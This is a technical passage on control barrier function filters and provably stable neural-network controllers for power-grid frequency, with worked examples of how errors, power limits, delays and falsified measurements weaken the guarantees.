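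A filter that acts late also needs frequent updates. If it holds a command for T seconds, it may let h fall at the initial rate a·h for that whole time, and h is still positive at the end only if a·T is less than 1. With a = 2, the filter must update more than twice a second. Even a = 0.5 requires an interval under two seconds, so automatic generation control, which sends new commands every few seconds, may be too slow. The filter also cannot respond to a loss that occurs just after an update until the next one, and in the example grid the frequency falls by 0.02 Hz every tenth of a second in the meantime.

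So a = 2 suits a fast, frequently updated battery with little stored energy, and a = 0.5 suits equipment that can't change its output quickly. Both choices still rely on the earlier assumption that the battery delivers the commanded power immediately.

### When the power arrives late

A hydro or steam plant takes time to follow its command. Let p be its actual output, and suppose that it closes the gap to the command u with a lag of τ seconds:

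dp/dt = (u − p)/τ

The frequency now responds to p, so dh/dt = 0.208 × (p − d), and the command no longer appears in the barrier condition. The filter's command therefore cannot immediately change the rate at which frequency changes. The command first appears in the second derivative of h, through dp/dt, so the barrier function has relative degree two.

The standard remedy is to treat the barrier condition as a limit in its own right. Define

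h₁ = dh/dt + a·h

and require

dh₁/dt ≥ −b·h₁

with a second positive constant b. The earlier proof now applies twice. If h₁ starts at or above zero, the new condition keeps it there, so dh/dt ≥ −a·h holds at all times. That in turn keeps h at or above zero if it started there. Solving the new condition for the command gives

u ≥ p + τ·[(a + b)(d − p) − 4.8·a·b·h]

This is still linear in u, so the filter can use the same kind of quadratic program. Control theorists call h with its chain of conditions a higher-order barrier function.

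As an extra condition, both h and h₁ must be at least zero in the starting state, and a sudden loss changes h₁ instantly. With a = 0.5, a 1 GW loss at 50 Hz leaves h₁ at −0.208 + 0.250, or +0.042, and the guarantee holds. The same loss at Δf = −0.1 Hz leaves it at −0.208 + 0.200, or −0.008, so the guarantee fails before the filter has computed anything. In the same state, a battery that responded immediately could restore the condition by supplying 40 MW.

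Losing the guarantee doesn't always mean measurably crossing the limit. If b = 0.5 and the filter continues to apply its second condition, the frequency after the loss at −0.1 Hz would cross 49.5 Hz only after 48 seconds, and by an amount too small for any instrument to measure. If it starts at −0.3 Hz instead, the frequency crosses the limit after 1.8 seconds and reaches 49.47 Hz, even when the plant delivers exactly what the formula specifies.

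Choosing a = 2 extends the set of acceptable starting states down to −0.396 Hz but requires a larger command. For a plant with a one-second lag and a = b = 2, a 1 GW loss at that lowest starting point needs an immediate command of 2 GW, because a slow plant moves fast enough only when the command exceeds the loss. The larger starting set is useful only if the plant can act on such a command.

Each further delay between command and power requires another differentiation and adds another condition on the starting state. For example, a turbine whose governor must first move a valve has relative degree three. The earlier requirement that the starting set restrict frequency, its rate of change and reserve together follows from these conditions.

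### What voltage limits add

Voltage has no counterpart to the swing equation in most grid models. Dall'Anese and colleagues write a detailed model as differential equations for the machines and their controls, joined to algebraic equations for the network. If the model describes alternating voltages by their size and phase, the bus voltages satisfy

0 = g(x, V, w)

at each moment, where x contains the states of the machines and controls, V the voltages and w the loads and other outside influences.

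To apply the barrier condition to h(V) = (V − V_min)(V_max − V), the filter needs dV/dt, and it has to get it indirectly. Since g stays at zero, its total derivative is zero too:

(∂g/∂x)·dx/dt + (∂g/∂V)·dV/dt + (∂g/∂w)·dw/dt = 0

Solving for dV/dt requires the matrix ∂g/∂V to be invertible. Near voltage collapse, the matrix is nearly singular, so a small change in load produces a very large change in voltage, and the filter's formula becomes unreliable where the limit matters most. The last term contains the rate at which loads change, which is why Albustami and colleagues assumed that disturbances change continuously and at a bounded rate.

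If a command enters the network equations directly, the voltage changes as soon as the command does, so a condition on the voltage's rate of change, dV/dt, comes too late. The filter must instead check the voltage that the command would produce. Suppose an inverter holds a bus at 0.91 per unit by supplying reactive power, the component of alternating power that mainly supports voltage, and the lower limit is 0.90. If withdrawing 100 megavolt-amperes reactive would lower the voltage by 0.02, the filter can let a controller withdraw at most 50.

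An inverter's reactive power also changes the voltage at neighbouring buses, so its filter needs constraints for all the buses the inverter affects and a network model accurate enough to predict the effect. A short circuit or an opened line replaces g with a different function, which makes the voltage jump. No condition on a rate of change can rule out this jump, so the designer has to check the voltage after each possible event separately.

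### Two designs for grids

Zhang and Cortés applied barrier functions to grid frequency in 2018, crediting a 2017 paper by Ames and colleagues on quadratic programs for safety-critical systems. They give each controlled bus its own swing equation and frequency limits. Their controller does nothing while frequency stays between two thresholds inside those limits. When frequency passes a threshold, the controller adds or removes the least power that satisfies the barrier condition. Because each bus has only one command, a formula gives that amount without a quadratic program.

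The controller is distributed, so each bus needs only its own frequency, the local generation and demand, and the power on the lines that meet there, all of which it can measure on site. The measured line flows already include the effect of the rest of the network, so the bus doesn't have to know what its neighbours are doing. The proof also shows that the controller can't guarantee frequency limits at a bus with no controllable power of its own, because nothing there can counter a disturbance that pushes the frequency across the boundary.

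The design was tested on the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard test network with 10 generators and, in this version, about 6 GW of load. Three generators had controllers, with limits of 59.8 and 60.2 Hz and thresholds of 59.9 and 60.1 Hz. In one run, another generator lost all its output for 30 seconds. The frequency at one of the three controlled generators fell below 59.8 Hz several times without control, but never with it. In another run, power at every bus without a generator swung by up to 30%. All three frequencies fell below the lower limit without control and stayed within the limits with it. When the controllers came on only after 12 seconds, with the frequencies already too low, they brought all three back within the limits without any further dip.

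These results are stronger evidence for the mathematics than for the performance of any particular piece of equipment. In the model, commanded power appears at once, so the relative degree is one, and the controller has no built-in maximum output. Zhang and Cortés calculate how large the command can become for a given range of starting states, which a designer can use to choose equipment.

A follow-up, *Transient frequency control with regional cooperation for power networks* (2018), describes a controller that shares the control effort among nearby buses. The controller plans several seconds ahead, treating the frequency limits as hard constraints and minimising the total control effort. Doing this for a whole network would require collecting every measurement and solving one large problem at each step, which the paper describes as impractical for large grids. The controller therefore divides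 the network into regions and treats the power crossing each region's border as constant over the planning period. In the 39-bus test, the three protected generators stayed within their limits, and the control signals shown returned to zero within 20 seconds. The guarantee requires sufficiently short time steps, and the paper omits its proofs.

With wind turbines, the problem may instead be deciding when to switch a function on. A turbine can imitate inertia by drawing energy from its spinning blades, but responding to every small fluctuation strains the machine and wastes wind power. Operators therefore set a deadband, a range of frequencies within which the turbine doesn't respond. *Set Theory-Based Safety Supervisory Control for Wind Turbines*, by Zhang, Raoufat and colleagues, replaces the fixed deadband with a computed set. This set contains grid states from which the frequency will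 stay within its limit for every loss in the disturbance class, provided the turbine starts responding immediately.

The team finds the set by searching for a barrier certificate, a polynomial B that is positive wherever the frequency violates its limit and never increases along any path the supported grid can take. A supported grid that starts with B at or below zero can therefore never violate the limit. B has the opposite sign convention to h. A supervisor evaluates B continuously and switches on the turbine's support before B becomes positive. Because the model includes turbine power and valve position, B already accounts for the delays that made the extra conditions on h₁ necessary. The designer doesn't have to derive those conditions by hand, but has to run a heavy computation instead.

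The test again used the 39-bus system, now with more than half its generation from wind, a limit of 59 Hz and the loss of a 400 MW plant. The supervisor could wait about a second before switching on strong support from one wind plant, but only 0.5 to 0.7 seconds before switching on weaker support from three. In both cases the lowest average frequency came very close to 59 Hz. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the computed set is almost as large as it can be, but it also means that the design has almost no margin. They deliberately made no allowance for local differences, and the frequency at individual generators briefly fell below the limit while the average stayed above it.

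The model uses an average because including every machine would make the computation intractable. The supervisor also needs an up-to-date inertia value. When the team lowered the inertia constant of the largest equivalent generator from 5 seconds to 1, the supervisor had to act within about 0.2 seconds, and a supervisor computed for the old value acted too late. Their solution is a slower loop that recomputes the set whenever the mix of running plants changes.

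### Why the source of the command does not matter

The nominal command, u_nom, appears only in the quantity that the quadratic program minimises, and the invariance proof uses only the constraints. The frequency bound is therefore the same whether u_nom comes from a neural network, a fixed rule or a random number generator. Zhang and Cortés's invariance result likewise covers any input that satisfies the inequality, provided the grid equations still have a unique solution.

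Command filtering is attractive for AI controllers because nobody has to reason about every output a large neural network could produce. Some designers also run the filter while the controller is still learning, so that exploratory commands can't push the frequency outside its limits.

The proof also covers hostile commands, but the filter still lets them push the frequency close to its limit. Suppose the grid is in balance at 50 Hz and a faulty controller keeps commanding the battery to charge at full power. With a = 0.5, the filter allows 1.2 GW of charging at first, then less and less, and after five seconds the frequency is 49.54 Hz. The frequency stays near the limit for as long as the command continues, and the property holds throughout. If the grid then loses 1 GW, the battery has to switch instantly from charging at 0.1 GW to discharging at 0.9 GW. If the same loss had happened at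 50 Hz, the battery would have had 0.4 seconds before it needed to discharge.

For a slow plant the same behaviour destroys the guarantee, because the loss makes h₁ negative. The designer can prevent this by keeping room for the next loss. Before any loss has happened, the filter enforces

dh/dt + a·h ≥ 0.208

where 0.208 is the amount by which a 1 GW loss lowers the left-hand side. With a = 0.5, no controller can then hold the frequency steady below 49.917 Hz. With a = 2, the floor is 49.604 Hz. The AI loses some freedom in normal operation, and in exchange the starting condition holds whenever the loss comes.

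Stability is harder to guarantee with an AI controller. Zhang and Cortés prove that their grid settles to a steady point, but their proof requires each controller always to push the frequency towards its final value or do nothing. An AI controller's nominal command may not follow this rule, and a filter that checks only the frequency limits would let the AI drive the grid back and forth within them. The designer can add the rule to the program as another constraint. Since the final frequency is rarely known in advance, the follow-up paper replaces the rule with a condition based on fixed thresholds. The added constraint lets the filter guarantee stability too, but the filter then overrides the AI more often, even when the frequency isn't near a limit.

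## What is lost when power, speed or the model falls short

The proof in the previous section assumed that the filter had an exact value for the power shortfall and that the battery delivered every command immediately. Real equipment meets neither assumption. Some errors only push the frequency past its limit by an amount that a designer can calculate and allow for in advance, but others remove the guarantee.

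### How an error becomes a distance in hertz

Take the 30 GW grid with H = 4 s, a limit of 49.5 Hz, h = Δf + 0.5 and a = 0.5 per second. The grid loses 1 GW and no other plant responds, but the filter puts the shortfall at 0.8 GW. Once the filter is acting, the battery supplies 0.2 GW less than the barrier condition requires, which makes the frequency fall 0.042 Hz per second faster than the filter intends. Let δ be the largest such excess that all errors together can cause. The barrier condition then weakens to

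dh/dt ≥ −a·h − δ

The earlier proof needs only one change, which is to multiply h + δ/a by e^(at) instead of h. The product still never decreases, so

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−at) − (δ/a)·(1 − e^(−at))

In the long run this guarantees only h ≥ −δ/a. In the example, δ/a is 0.083 Hz. The frequency crosses the 49.5 Hz limit four seconds after the loss and settles δ/a below it, at 49.417 Hz.

Kolathaya and Ames (2018) proved the general result in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. Engineers already left buffers around their limits, but Kolathaya and Ames found no published method for calculating how large those buffers should be. They mention a lane-keeping controller that breached narrow lanes because of small sensing errors, and flying robots that collided because of delays. Their property, input-to-state safety, requires the system to stay in a slightly enlarged safe set, with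 the enlargement depending on the size of the disturbance. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) adds that the enlarged set must shrink back to the original when the disturbance is zero. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the idea to robots whose actual inputs differ from their commands.

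A finite margin does not always exist. Kolathaya and Ames give the example dx/dt = −x + x²u with the limit x ≤ 2. With u = 0 the system is safe, because x shrinks towards zero. But adding a constant disturbance of 1 to u when x is 2 makes x grow without bound, because the effect of the disturbance grows with x². If the controller adds −x² to its command, which pushes hardest where the disturbance has the most effect, x stays below 2.25. Grid frequency is easier to handle because a missing gigawatt has the same effect at every frequency.

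The table applies the formula to four errors after the 1 GW loss.

| Error | δ with a = 0.5 | Settles below the limit by (a = 0.5) | Settles below the limit by (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall underestimated by 0.2 GW | 0.042 Hz/s | 0.083 Hz | 0.021 Hz |
| Battery delivers 90% of its command | 0.023 Hz/s | 0.046 Hz | 0.012 Hz |
| RoCoF reading 0.02 Hz/s too high | 0.020 Hz/s | 0.040 Hz | 0.010 Hz |
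| Frequency reading 0.02 Hz too high | 0.010 Hz/s | 0.020 Hz | 0.020 Hz |

If all four errors occur together, their δ values add up and, with a = 0.5, the frequency settles 0.19 Hz below the limit. Raising a reduces the effect of the first three errors but makes the filter act later and more abruptly. It does not help with a wrong frequency reading, because the filter then applies the limit to the wrong value.

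### Tightening the design limit

The remedy is to give the filter a stricter limit than the grid has to meet. If the possible error is 0.2 GW and a is 0.5, a filter designed for 49.583 Hz keeps the frequency at or above 49.5 Hz. Adding 0.2 GW to every estimate of the shortfall has the same effect, since both raise the smallest allowed command by 0.2 GW.

This margin has drawbacks even when the estimate is right. In that case, with the turbines from the previous section responding, the stricter filter starts discharging the battery immediately after the loss instead of 0.4 seconds later. The battery's peak output rises from 0.30 to 0.42 GW and the energy it supplies from 0.92 to 1.7 gigajoules, while the nadir rises from 49.53 to 49.60 Hz. The AI controller also has less freedom, because the filter now corrects commands that were safe.

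A band may be too narrow for the margin. Taking 0.083 Hz off each end requires a band more than 0.167 Hz wide, but the continental normal range of 49.95 to 50.05 Hz is only 0.1 Hz wide. With a = 0.5 and this error, no tightened limit can guarantee that frequency stays in that range.

The margin also depends on the accuracy of δ, which has to come from equipment tests and knowledge of the grid's equations. If the real error is 0.3 GW and the designer allowed for 0.2 GW, the frequency settles 0.042 Hz below the true limit, even though the proof is correct.

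### Too little power

A battery that can't supply the required power causes a different kind of failure. Suppose it has only 0.6 GW available and no other plant responds to the 1 GW loss. With a = 0.5, the filter's command reaches 0.6 GW when the frequency is 0.33 Hz below nominal, 2.2 seconds after the loss. The grid then stays 0.4 GW short, and the frequency falls by 0.083 Hz per second. It crosses 49.5 Hz two seconds later and reaches 49.0 Hz, where continental load shedding begins, six seconds after that.

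The δ/a formula gives no bound here. It requires a fixed δ, but the gap between the power the filter requires and the power available keeps growing as the frequency falls.

Changing the parameter a affects only when the frequency crosses the limit. With a = 2 the filter acts later, and the frequency crosses after 2.9 seconds instead of 4.2. Even a battery that discharged at 0.6 GW from the first instant would only delay the crossing to six seconds. To prevent the crossing, the designer has to add power, reduce the largest loss in the disturbance class, or rely on other plants.

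Counting on other plants can change whether a battery is large enough. If the example's turbines respond, the filter never needs more than 0.30 GW, so a 0.6 GW battery is more than enough. But the guarantee then depends on the turbines' governors having enough reserve and acting as fast as the model assumes, which a proof that considers only the battery doesn't cover.

Least intervention also requires a more powerful battery. With the same turbines, a battery that discharged at a constant 0.13 GW from the moment of the loss would keep the frequency above 49.5 Hz. The filter with a = 0.5 needs more than twice that power because it acts only once the barrier condition requires it.

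### Too little speed

Tuning can compensate for a slow battery. Suppose the battery has enough power but can raise its output by only 0.5 GW per second. It needs two seconds to replace the lost gigawatt, and the frequency falls by 0.208 Hz in that time. The battery therefore has to start before the frequency drops below 49.71 Hz.

With a = 0.5, the filter starts acting at 49.92 Hz and never requires a rise faster than 0.5 GW per second, so the limit holds. With a = 2, it starts at 49.60 Hz, which is too late, and the nadir is 49.40 Hz. A designer who knows the ramp limit can avoid this by choosing a smaller a, or by including the battery's output in the state and using the extra condition for slow plants from the previous section.

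### Slack variables

A saturated battery creates a practical problem for the filter's software. At 49.6 Hz the quadratic program must find a command of at least 0.76 GW that is also no more than 0.6 GW. No such command exists, so the solver returns nothing to send to the battery. Designers therefore often add a slack variable s, the amount of power by which the filter may miss its requirement:

minimise (u − u_nom)² + ρ·s²
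subject to u + s ≥ d − 4.8·a·h, s ≥ 0 and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

The penalty ρ is a large positive number. The program now always has a solution. At 49.6 Hz it returns 0.6 GW, or very nearly that, with s at about 0.16 GW. At 49.5 Hz, s is about 0.4 GW. The frequency still crosses the limit. Adding slack keeps the software running but gives up the guarantee, so the absence of solver failures is not evidence of safety. The value of s can at least trigger an alarm.

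Slack can weaken the guarantee even when the battery has enough power, because under a quadratic penalty a little slack always gives a lower objective value than none. With ρ = 10 and a battery that can supply more than 1 GW, the frequency settles at 49.458 Hz if the controller's nominal command is zero, and at 49.417 Hz if the nominal command is to charge at 1 GW. The source of the command now matters because the filter balances following the command against limiting slack, so a worse command leads to a worse result.

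A much larger ρ makes this effect negligible, and a penalty proportional to s rather than s² can remove it entirely. The penalty for correcting the command rises, per additional gigawatt, at twice the correction already made. If the filter never has to correct a command by more than 2 GW, this rate never exceeds 4 per gigawatt, so a larger penalty on s keeps s at zero until the battery reaches its limit. Capping the slack, as Albustami and colleagues do, restores a bound like δ/a, but the program can then again have no solution.

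### A wrong inertia value

The filter in the previous section calculates the shortfall from measured RoCoF and the grid's inertia. The effect of an error in the inertia value depends on how often the filter repeats the calculation.

Suppose the filter calculates the shortfall once, just after the loss, while the battery is idle. The true inertia constant is 4 s, but the filter uses 3.2 s. It therefore calculates a shortfall of 0.8 GW from a RoCoF of −0.208 Hz per second, the same error as at the start of this section. The frequency settles 0.10 Hz below the limit rather than 0.083 Hz because the filter also uses the low inertia value to convert its margin h into power. An inertia value that is too high would not push the frequency below the limit here, since the battery would supply more power than necessary.

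Now let the filter repeat the calculation at every update. Write M for 2HS/f0, which is 4.8 GW per hertz per second in the example, and M′ for the value the filter uses. At update k the battery supplies u_k and the RoCoF is

r_k = (u_k − d)/M

The filter estimates the shortfall as u_k − M′·r_k. While the frequency limit determines the command, the next command is

u_(k+1) = u_k − M′·(r_k + a·h)

The correct command would be u* = d − M·a·h. Substituting r_k shows that the bracket equals (u_k − u*)/M, so

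u_(k+1) − u* = (1 − M′/M)·(u_k − u*)

This assumes that updates are frequent enough for h to barely change between them. If the inertia value is right, the filter reaches the correct command in one update. If M′ is half of M, the error in the command halves at each update. If M′ is 1.6 times M, the error changes sign at each update and shrinks by 40%. The command converges to the correct value whenever M′ is less than twice M, and the inertia error affects only how fast it converges. Above twice M, the error in the command grows. With a ratio of 2.5, an initial error of 0.1 GW reaches 0.76 GW after five updates, and the battery swings between supplying too much and too little until it hits its power limits.

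Repeating the calculation therefore changes which error in the inertia estimate is dangerous. A single calculation violates the limit when it underestimates inertia, while a repeated one diverges when it greatly overestimates it. Overestimation is more likely on a changing grid, because a stored inertia value becomes too high as inverters replace rotating machines. Moderate changes do no harm. With the two British minimums, for example, a filter set for 120 gigajoules on a grid with 102 has a ratio of 1.18 and still converges quickly.

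Delay reduces this tolerance sharply. Suppose the RoCoF reading is one update old, but the filter combines it with the present command. If e_k is the error in the command and q is M′/M, then

e_(k+1) = e_k − q·e_(k−1)

This converges only if q is below 1. With exactly the right inertia, the error can cycle through 0.1, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.1 and 0 GW forever. Longer delays lower the limit on q further.

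| Age of the RoCoF reading, in updates | Largest M′/M that converges |
|---|---|
| 0 | below 2 |
| 1 | below 1 |
| 2 | below 0.62 |
| 3 | below 0.45 |
| 5 | below 0.28 |

Updating faster can therefore lower the ratio a filter tolerates. If the reading is 50 milliseconds old, a filter that updates every 50 milliseconds tolerates ratios up to 1, while one that updates every 10 milliseconds tolerates ratios only up to 0.28.

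If the delay is known, the filter can combine each reading with the battery's output at the moment of the reading, which restores the limit of 2. If the delay is unknown or variable, the filter can instead make only part of each correction. Making a quarter of each correction raises the limit for a five-update delay from 0.28 to 1.14. The battery then responds more slowly, and its temporary power shortfall adds to δ.

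Zhang and Cortés do not need the inertia value, because their controller uses local power measurements rather than RoCoF. Errors in those measurements affect the controller directly. For bounded errors in power, line flows, frequency and damping, they prove that the frequency stays within limits widened by Δ on each side. But the controller's reaction levels off as the frequency moves further out, so if the combined errors exceed the design parameter γ, no Δ satisfies their condition.

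### A filter that uses only local measurements

A large grid has many inverters, and each one's power affects the frequency at the others. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) starts from an ideal filter that accounts for this. The filter adds a power correction to the command of every grid-following inverter, and a single quadratic program chooses all the corrections.

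The ideal filter keeps frequencies within their limits for all time, provided the inverters have unlimited power. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese treat it as a benchmark but call it impractical to implement directly. The filter needs information from the whole grid. In their reduced model, the frequency at an inverter's bus is a weighted average of the synchronous generators' frequencies, so its rate of change depends on every generator's speed and turbine power, the power flows and all the loads. The corrections are also coupled, because power from one inverter affects the rate of change at other inverters' buses.

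Their local version works because the RoCoF at each bus already contains the combined effect of the generators, the loads and the other inverters. An inverter that measures its own RoCoF doesn't have to calculate those effects. For the lower limit, its correction z follows

ε·dz/dt = −z + max(0, z − k·(RoCoF + a·h))

where h is the distance of the local frequency from its limit, k is a gain and ε is a time constant in seconds. If the frequency is falling faster than the barrier condition allows, the bracket is negative and z rises. Once the frequency has enough margin, z decays to zero. A mirror-image term handles the upper limit. If the rest of the grid stood still, z would settle at a solution of the ideal program.

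For one machine, a digital controller whose time step equals ε follows the update rule derived above, with k in place of M′. The proofs use the same limit, requiring k/M to be below 2 for one machine and placing a corresponding condition on a matrix of gains and inertias for the whole grid. The proofs need these conditions, but convergence does not always depend on them. With one machine, perfect measurements and continuous updates, the correction would converge for any positive k.

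The filter loses its exact guarantee when it operates locally, because z needs time to follow the ideal correction. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese instead bound the distance between the grid's actual path and its path under the ideal filter. With perfect measurements and a matching start, this bound shrinks to zero as ε does. Measurement errors add a term that no choice of ε removes. This term depends on the RoCoF error plus a times the frequency error, the same combination that gives δ in the simple example. The bound also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the time the filter is active, so it's more useful for showing which errors matter than for setting a margin in hertz.

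The bound also depends on how fast loads and power references change, which matters when an AI controller sets those references. Under the ideal filter, the frequency limits hold whatever references the controller sets, but under the local filter, a rapidly changing reference can push the frequency further past the limit before z catches up.

The design model leaves out the inverters' internal controls and assumes that commanded power appears immediately. To test the filter under more realistic conditions, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese used a detailed electromagnetic simulation of a modified IEEE 39-bus system. The simulation includes the dynamics of the lines, the inverters' current controls and the phase-locked loops that measure frequency. The test increased the load by a total of 525 MW at three buses and required the frequency at every inverter bus to stay within 0.07 Hz of 60 Hz.

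With five inverter buses and five generators, the filter kept all inverter-bus frequencies within the limits in both the reduced and the detailed model, whereas several fell below the limit without it. The filter also made the dips at the generators smaller. It held the limits with seven inverter buses and three generators as well. There, the ideal program has no unique solution because many combinations of inverter power have the same effect on the generators.

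When the first test was repeated with power caps, the corrections at buses 34 and 36 exceeded what the inverters could deliver, and the frequency at bus 36 fell below its limit. The local filter has no slack variable and cuts off each correction at the inverter's maximum. In general, this doesn't make the best use of the remaining power, because each inverter responds only to conditions at its own bus. The internal value z can also keep rising while the output is at its maximum, and then takes time to come down. In the tests, the corrections returned towards zero as the frequencies recovered.

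The filter also has to be very fast. Neither model showed a violation for the tested values of ε up to about 0.012 s. Above that, violations appeared and grew, starting earlier and growing faster in the detailed model. One cycle at 60 Hz lasts 0.0167 s, so the filter has to act in less than a cycle. In the experiments, the time constant for estimating RoCoF was even shorter. This leaves little time for smoothing, and differentiating a noisy frequency signal amplifies the noise.

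A designer who used only the reduced model would have accepted a value of ε that violates the limit in the detailed one. Dall'Anese and colleagues therefore recommend separate models for design and validation. If a validation run shows that an omitted effect matters, the designer adds it to the simple model and repeats the design. But the detailed model is still a simulation, and the 0.012 s applies to one network and one disturbance. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese leave digital updates with delayed measurements and delayed power to future work, and the one-machine calculation above shows how much tolerance such delays can remove.

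### False measurements

The analysis so far assumes that measurement errors are accidental and limited in size, but an attacker can make them as large as the communication system allows. The effect depends on whether the false data reach the controller or the filter.

Mohamed, Kundur and Khalaf (2023), in *On the Use of Safety Critical Control for Cyber-Physical Security*, studied an attack in which corrupted measurements mislead a control centre into sending a generator harmful commands, until the generator's own relays disconnect it. They place a barrier filter at the generator, where it uses local measurements to enforce limits on frequency and RoCoF. The filter handles a command based on false data like any other bad nominal command, so it doesn't have to detect the attack or reconstruct the true data.

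Because the generator takes time to follow a command, the filter evaluates its barrier functions on a prediction of the state 250 milliseconds ahead. Mohamed and colleagues simulated a rural microgrid in Ontario, running on its own with a 2.5 megavolt-ampere generator. The filter kept frequency and RoCoF within the relay settings during attacks that would otherwise have tripped the generator, and it did not intervene during weaker disturbances. They also tested a sudden increase in load and a short circuit, to check that the filter didn't interfere with normal recovery or protection. Any intervention by the filter can raise an alarm so that the operator knows to inspect the communication network.

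The frequency barrier function is printed as 0.03 minus the square of the relative frequency deviation, which reaches zero only at a deviation of about 17%, whereas the relay acts at 3%. The simulated frequency stayed within the relay setting, so the software presumably squares the limit as well. A proof based on the printed formula would guarantee only that the deviation stays within about 17%, which is too wide to keep the relay from acting.

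The protection depends on the filter's measurements being accurate. Mohamed and colleagues regard tampering with local measurements as highly infeasible, but they also need an estimate of turbine and governor states that the filter can't measure directly. If someone falsifies the filter's readings by a limited amount, the δ/a margin applies as it does to any other error, but beyond that amount there is no guarantee. For example, if the frequency reading in the 30 GW example freezes at 50 Hz, the filter with a = 0.5 still calculates a full margin of 0.5 Hz after the 1 GW loss and lets the frequency fall by up to 0.25 Hz per second. The frequency actually falls at 0.21 Hz per second, so the filter never intervenes. The frequency crosses 49.5 Hz after 2.4 seconds and reaches the first load-shedding threshold after 4.8 seconds.

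A second, independent frequency sensor would reveal the frozen reading, but RoCoF calculated from the same signal would not, because a frozen frequency gives a RoCoF of zero. The filter designed by Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese derives both frequency and RoCoF from one phase-locked loop, so a single false signal can disable it.

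## Learned controllers that carry their own guarantee

A command filter corrects a neural network's output without changing the network. Designers can instead restrict the network itself so that training can only produce a stable or safe controller. Early designs for frequency control guaranteed stability by requiring the shape of the controller's response to follow a simple rule.

### Why a response of the right shape is stable

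Engineers use a barrier function to prove that the grid never enters certain states. To prove stability, which concerns where the grid ends up, they usually use a Lyapunov function. This is a function V of the grid's state that is zero at the steady operating point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing whenever the grid is away from that point. The energy of a ball rolling to rest in a bowl is one example.

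Take the 30 GW grid with H = 4 s and a battery whose output u depends only on the frequency deviation Δf. M is again 4.8 GW per hertz per second. After a loss of d gigawatts, with no other plant responding,

M·dΔf/dt = u(Δf) − d

The frequency is steady at the deviation Δf* where u(Δf*) = d. Now let

V = ½·M·(Δf − Δf*)²

Differentiating V and substituting the first equation gives

dV/dt = (Δf − Δf*)·(u(Δf) − u(Δf*))

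Suppose the battery always supplies more power at a lower frequency. When the frequency is above its steady value, the first bracket is positive and the second is negative. Below the steady value, the signs reverse. The product is negative either way, so V falls until the frequency reaches Δf*. The response can be a straight line, a curve or a neural network, as long as it is monotone, meaning it never weakens as the deviation grows.

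Turbines with droop don't spoil the proof. Let q be the power they add, K their droop of 4 GW per hertz and τ their lag. Adding the term (τ/2K)·(q − q*)² to V, where q* is the steady value of q, changes the result to

dV/dt = (Δf − Δf*)·(u(Δf) − u(Δf*)) − (q − q*)²/K

Neither term on the right can be positive.

The frequency can keep falling even if the battery always opposes the deviation. Suppose the battery's output rises in a straight line to 1.2 GW at 49.8 Hz, then drops by 0.2 GW for every further 0.1 Hz the frequency falls. If the grid without turbines loses 1 GW at 50 Hz, the frequency settles at 49.83 Hz. If the same loss comes when the frequency is already at 49.65 Hz, the battery supplies only 0.9 GW, so the frequency falls further. The battery then supplies even less, which makes the frequency fall faster.

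### Building the shape into a network

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, proved a similar result for a grid with many machines. Each inverter sets its power from the frequency at its own bus, without communication. The response must be zero at the nominal frequency and monotone on both sides of it. The paper's neural network is designed so that it always meets these conditions.

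The network is a sum of simple pieces. Each piece is zero until the drop in frequency passes a threshold, and changes in a straight line from there. If x is the drop below 50 Hz, a network with three pieces could be

u = 0.2·max(x, 0) + 0.8·max(x − 0.1, 0) + 2·max(x − 0.3, 0)

The slope of the response is 0.2 GW per hertz at first, 1.0 after a drop of 0.1 Hz and 3.0 after 0.3 Hz. A weight can be negative as long as the running total of the weights never is. Cui and colleagues let the training program adjust the slopes directly and allow only slopes of zero or more, so the network is monotone at every stage of training. A second set of pieces handles frequencies above nominal, and the output stops at the inverter's power limits. With enough pieces, the network can approximate any reasonably smooth monotone response that passes through zero, so the restriction reduces performance only if the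 best response isn't monotone.

Cui and colleagues also trained an unconstrained network on the 39-bus test system. Its training loss levelled off normally, but in operation it was unstable and caused very large oscillations. The training runs lasted only two simulated seconds and started within 0.1 Hz of nominal, so a slowly growing oscillation would barely have affected the loss. The monotone network remained stable, even in simulations with detailed generators, turbines and frequency measurement. It also achieved a lower training loss, which penalizes both the largest frequency deviation and control effort, than the best linear droop.

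The proof holds for any inertia and any arrangement of lines, so it still applies after changes that would require recomputing a barrier filter. But it relies on simplified equations, with lossless lines, constant voltages, no turbine delays and power that arrives immediately. It also requires a steady point, which doesn't exist if a 0.6 GW battery alone has to cover a 1 GW loss.

The stability proof by Cui and colleagues covers fewer states than they claim. The proof that V falls requires the difference in voltage angle between connected buses, which determines the power flow between them, to stay below 90 degrees. They conclude that the grid reaches its steady point from any state in that range. But if two machines are turning at very different speeds, the angle difference between them can exceed 90 degrees before V has fallen far. Strictly, the guarantee covers only states in which V is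 too low for the angle difference to reach 90 degrees.

The monotone rule also sets no upper limit on the slope, and a steep slope can make the grid unstable when measurements arrive late. If the battery responds to a frequency reading half a second old, the one-machine grid without turbines becomes unstable once the slope exceeds about 15 GW per hertz. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the limit is about 75 GW per hertz. A designer can deal with this by capping the slopes during training.

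*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to returning the frequency to nominal at the lowest generation cost, and again proves stability. Its neural network responds to an accumulated error signal.

### From stability to frequency limits

A monotone network can be stable and still let the frequency fall too far. The stability proof covers a battery that adds 0.1 GW for each hertz of drop as well as one that adds 0.4 GW. Suppose the example's turbines respond with a 5-second lag. After the 1 GW loss, the nadir is 49.45 Hz with the 0.1 GW response, below the 49.5 Hz limit, and 49.52 Hz with the 0.4 GW response.

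The Lyapunov function does limit the excursion, because V can't exceed its starting value. For the same grid without a battery, this means the nadir is at least 49.18 Hz. The actual nadir is 49.43 Hz, so the bound is correct but too loose to prove most useful limits.

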